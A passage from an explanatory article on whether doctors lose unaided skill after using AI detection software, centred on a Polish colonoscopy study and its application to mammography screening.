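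The chest study still provides little evidence about readers who search less carefully, because CheXpert gave a probability for each abnormality and the radiologists had to enter their own estimate for each one. A mammogram reader gets no such reminder to look when the software marks nothing.

### When the software is switched off

All the losses described so far occur while the reader has the software, but doctors may also get worse at working without it. Researchers in Poland looked for this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

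In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

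| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of the software made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it.

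The last row of the table is a problem for this explanation. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. If the software helps at all, something else, such as a heavier workload, may have lowered detection in the later period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers list this as a possible confounder, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent examining each bowel.

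They also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. But their experience makes it equally hard to believe that the doctors lost a skill in that time. A drop in attention seems more plausible, and might be easier to reverse. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

Critics disagreed about what the result meant. In a letter published under the study's own title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, which is harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommended regular practice with the software off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried more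 about trainees, who might never learn to search systematically. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

If using the software makes doctors worse at working without it, randomised trials may overstate how much it helps, because doctors who use it on some patients may do worse than usual on the others. In the Polish data, the software appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% if one looks only at the later period.

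No study seems to have measured whether mammogram readers lose unaided skill after using software. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study in all of medicine, the Polish one, with direct evidence of such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues cite Du-Crow's mammography experiment as showing a similar effect, but its participants expected the software's marks to follow and had not lost the software after months of using it.

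Lehman's 107 radiologists provide the closest evidence on whether using CAD erodes skill. They used CAD for most of their examinations, and when they read without it their sensitivity was 89.6%, slightly above the 87.3% for all readings without CAD. This shows no sign of lost skill, but differences between sites could hide a loss, and nobody recorded how these radiologists had performed before they started using CAD.

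The effect is harder to study in mammography because doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of colonoscopies, but only about five in 1,000 screening mammograms are from women with cancer. The Polish comparison covered 1,443 colonoscopies, and the same number of mammograms would contain about seven cancers. Researchers could instead test how well readers do without the software on a fixed set of mammograms before their clinic adopts it, and on a matched set a year or two later. Readers whose clinics have not adopted it would take the same tests for comparison. Researchers would also need to include trainees, because a reader who has always had the software has no earlier unaided performance to compare.
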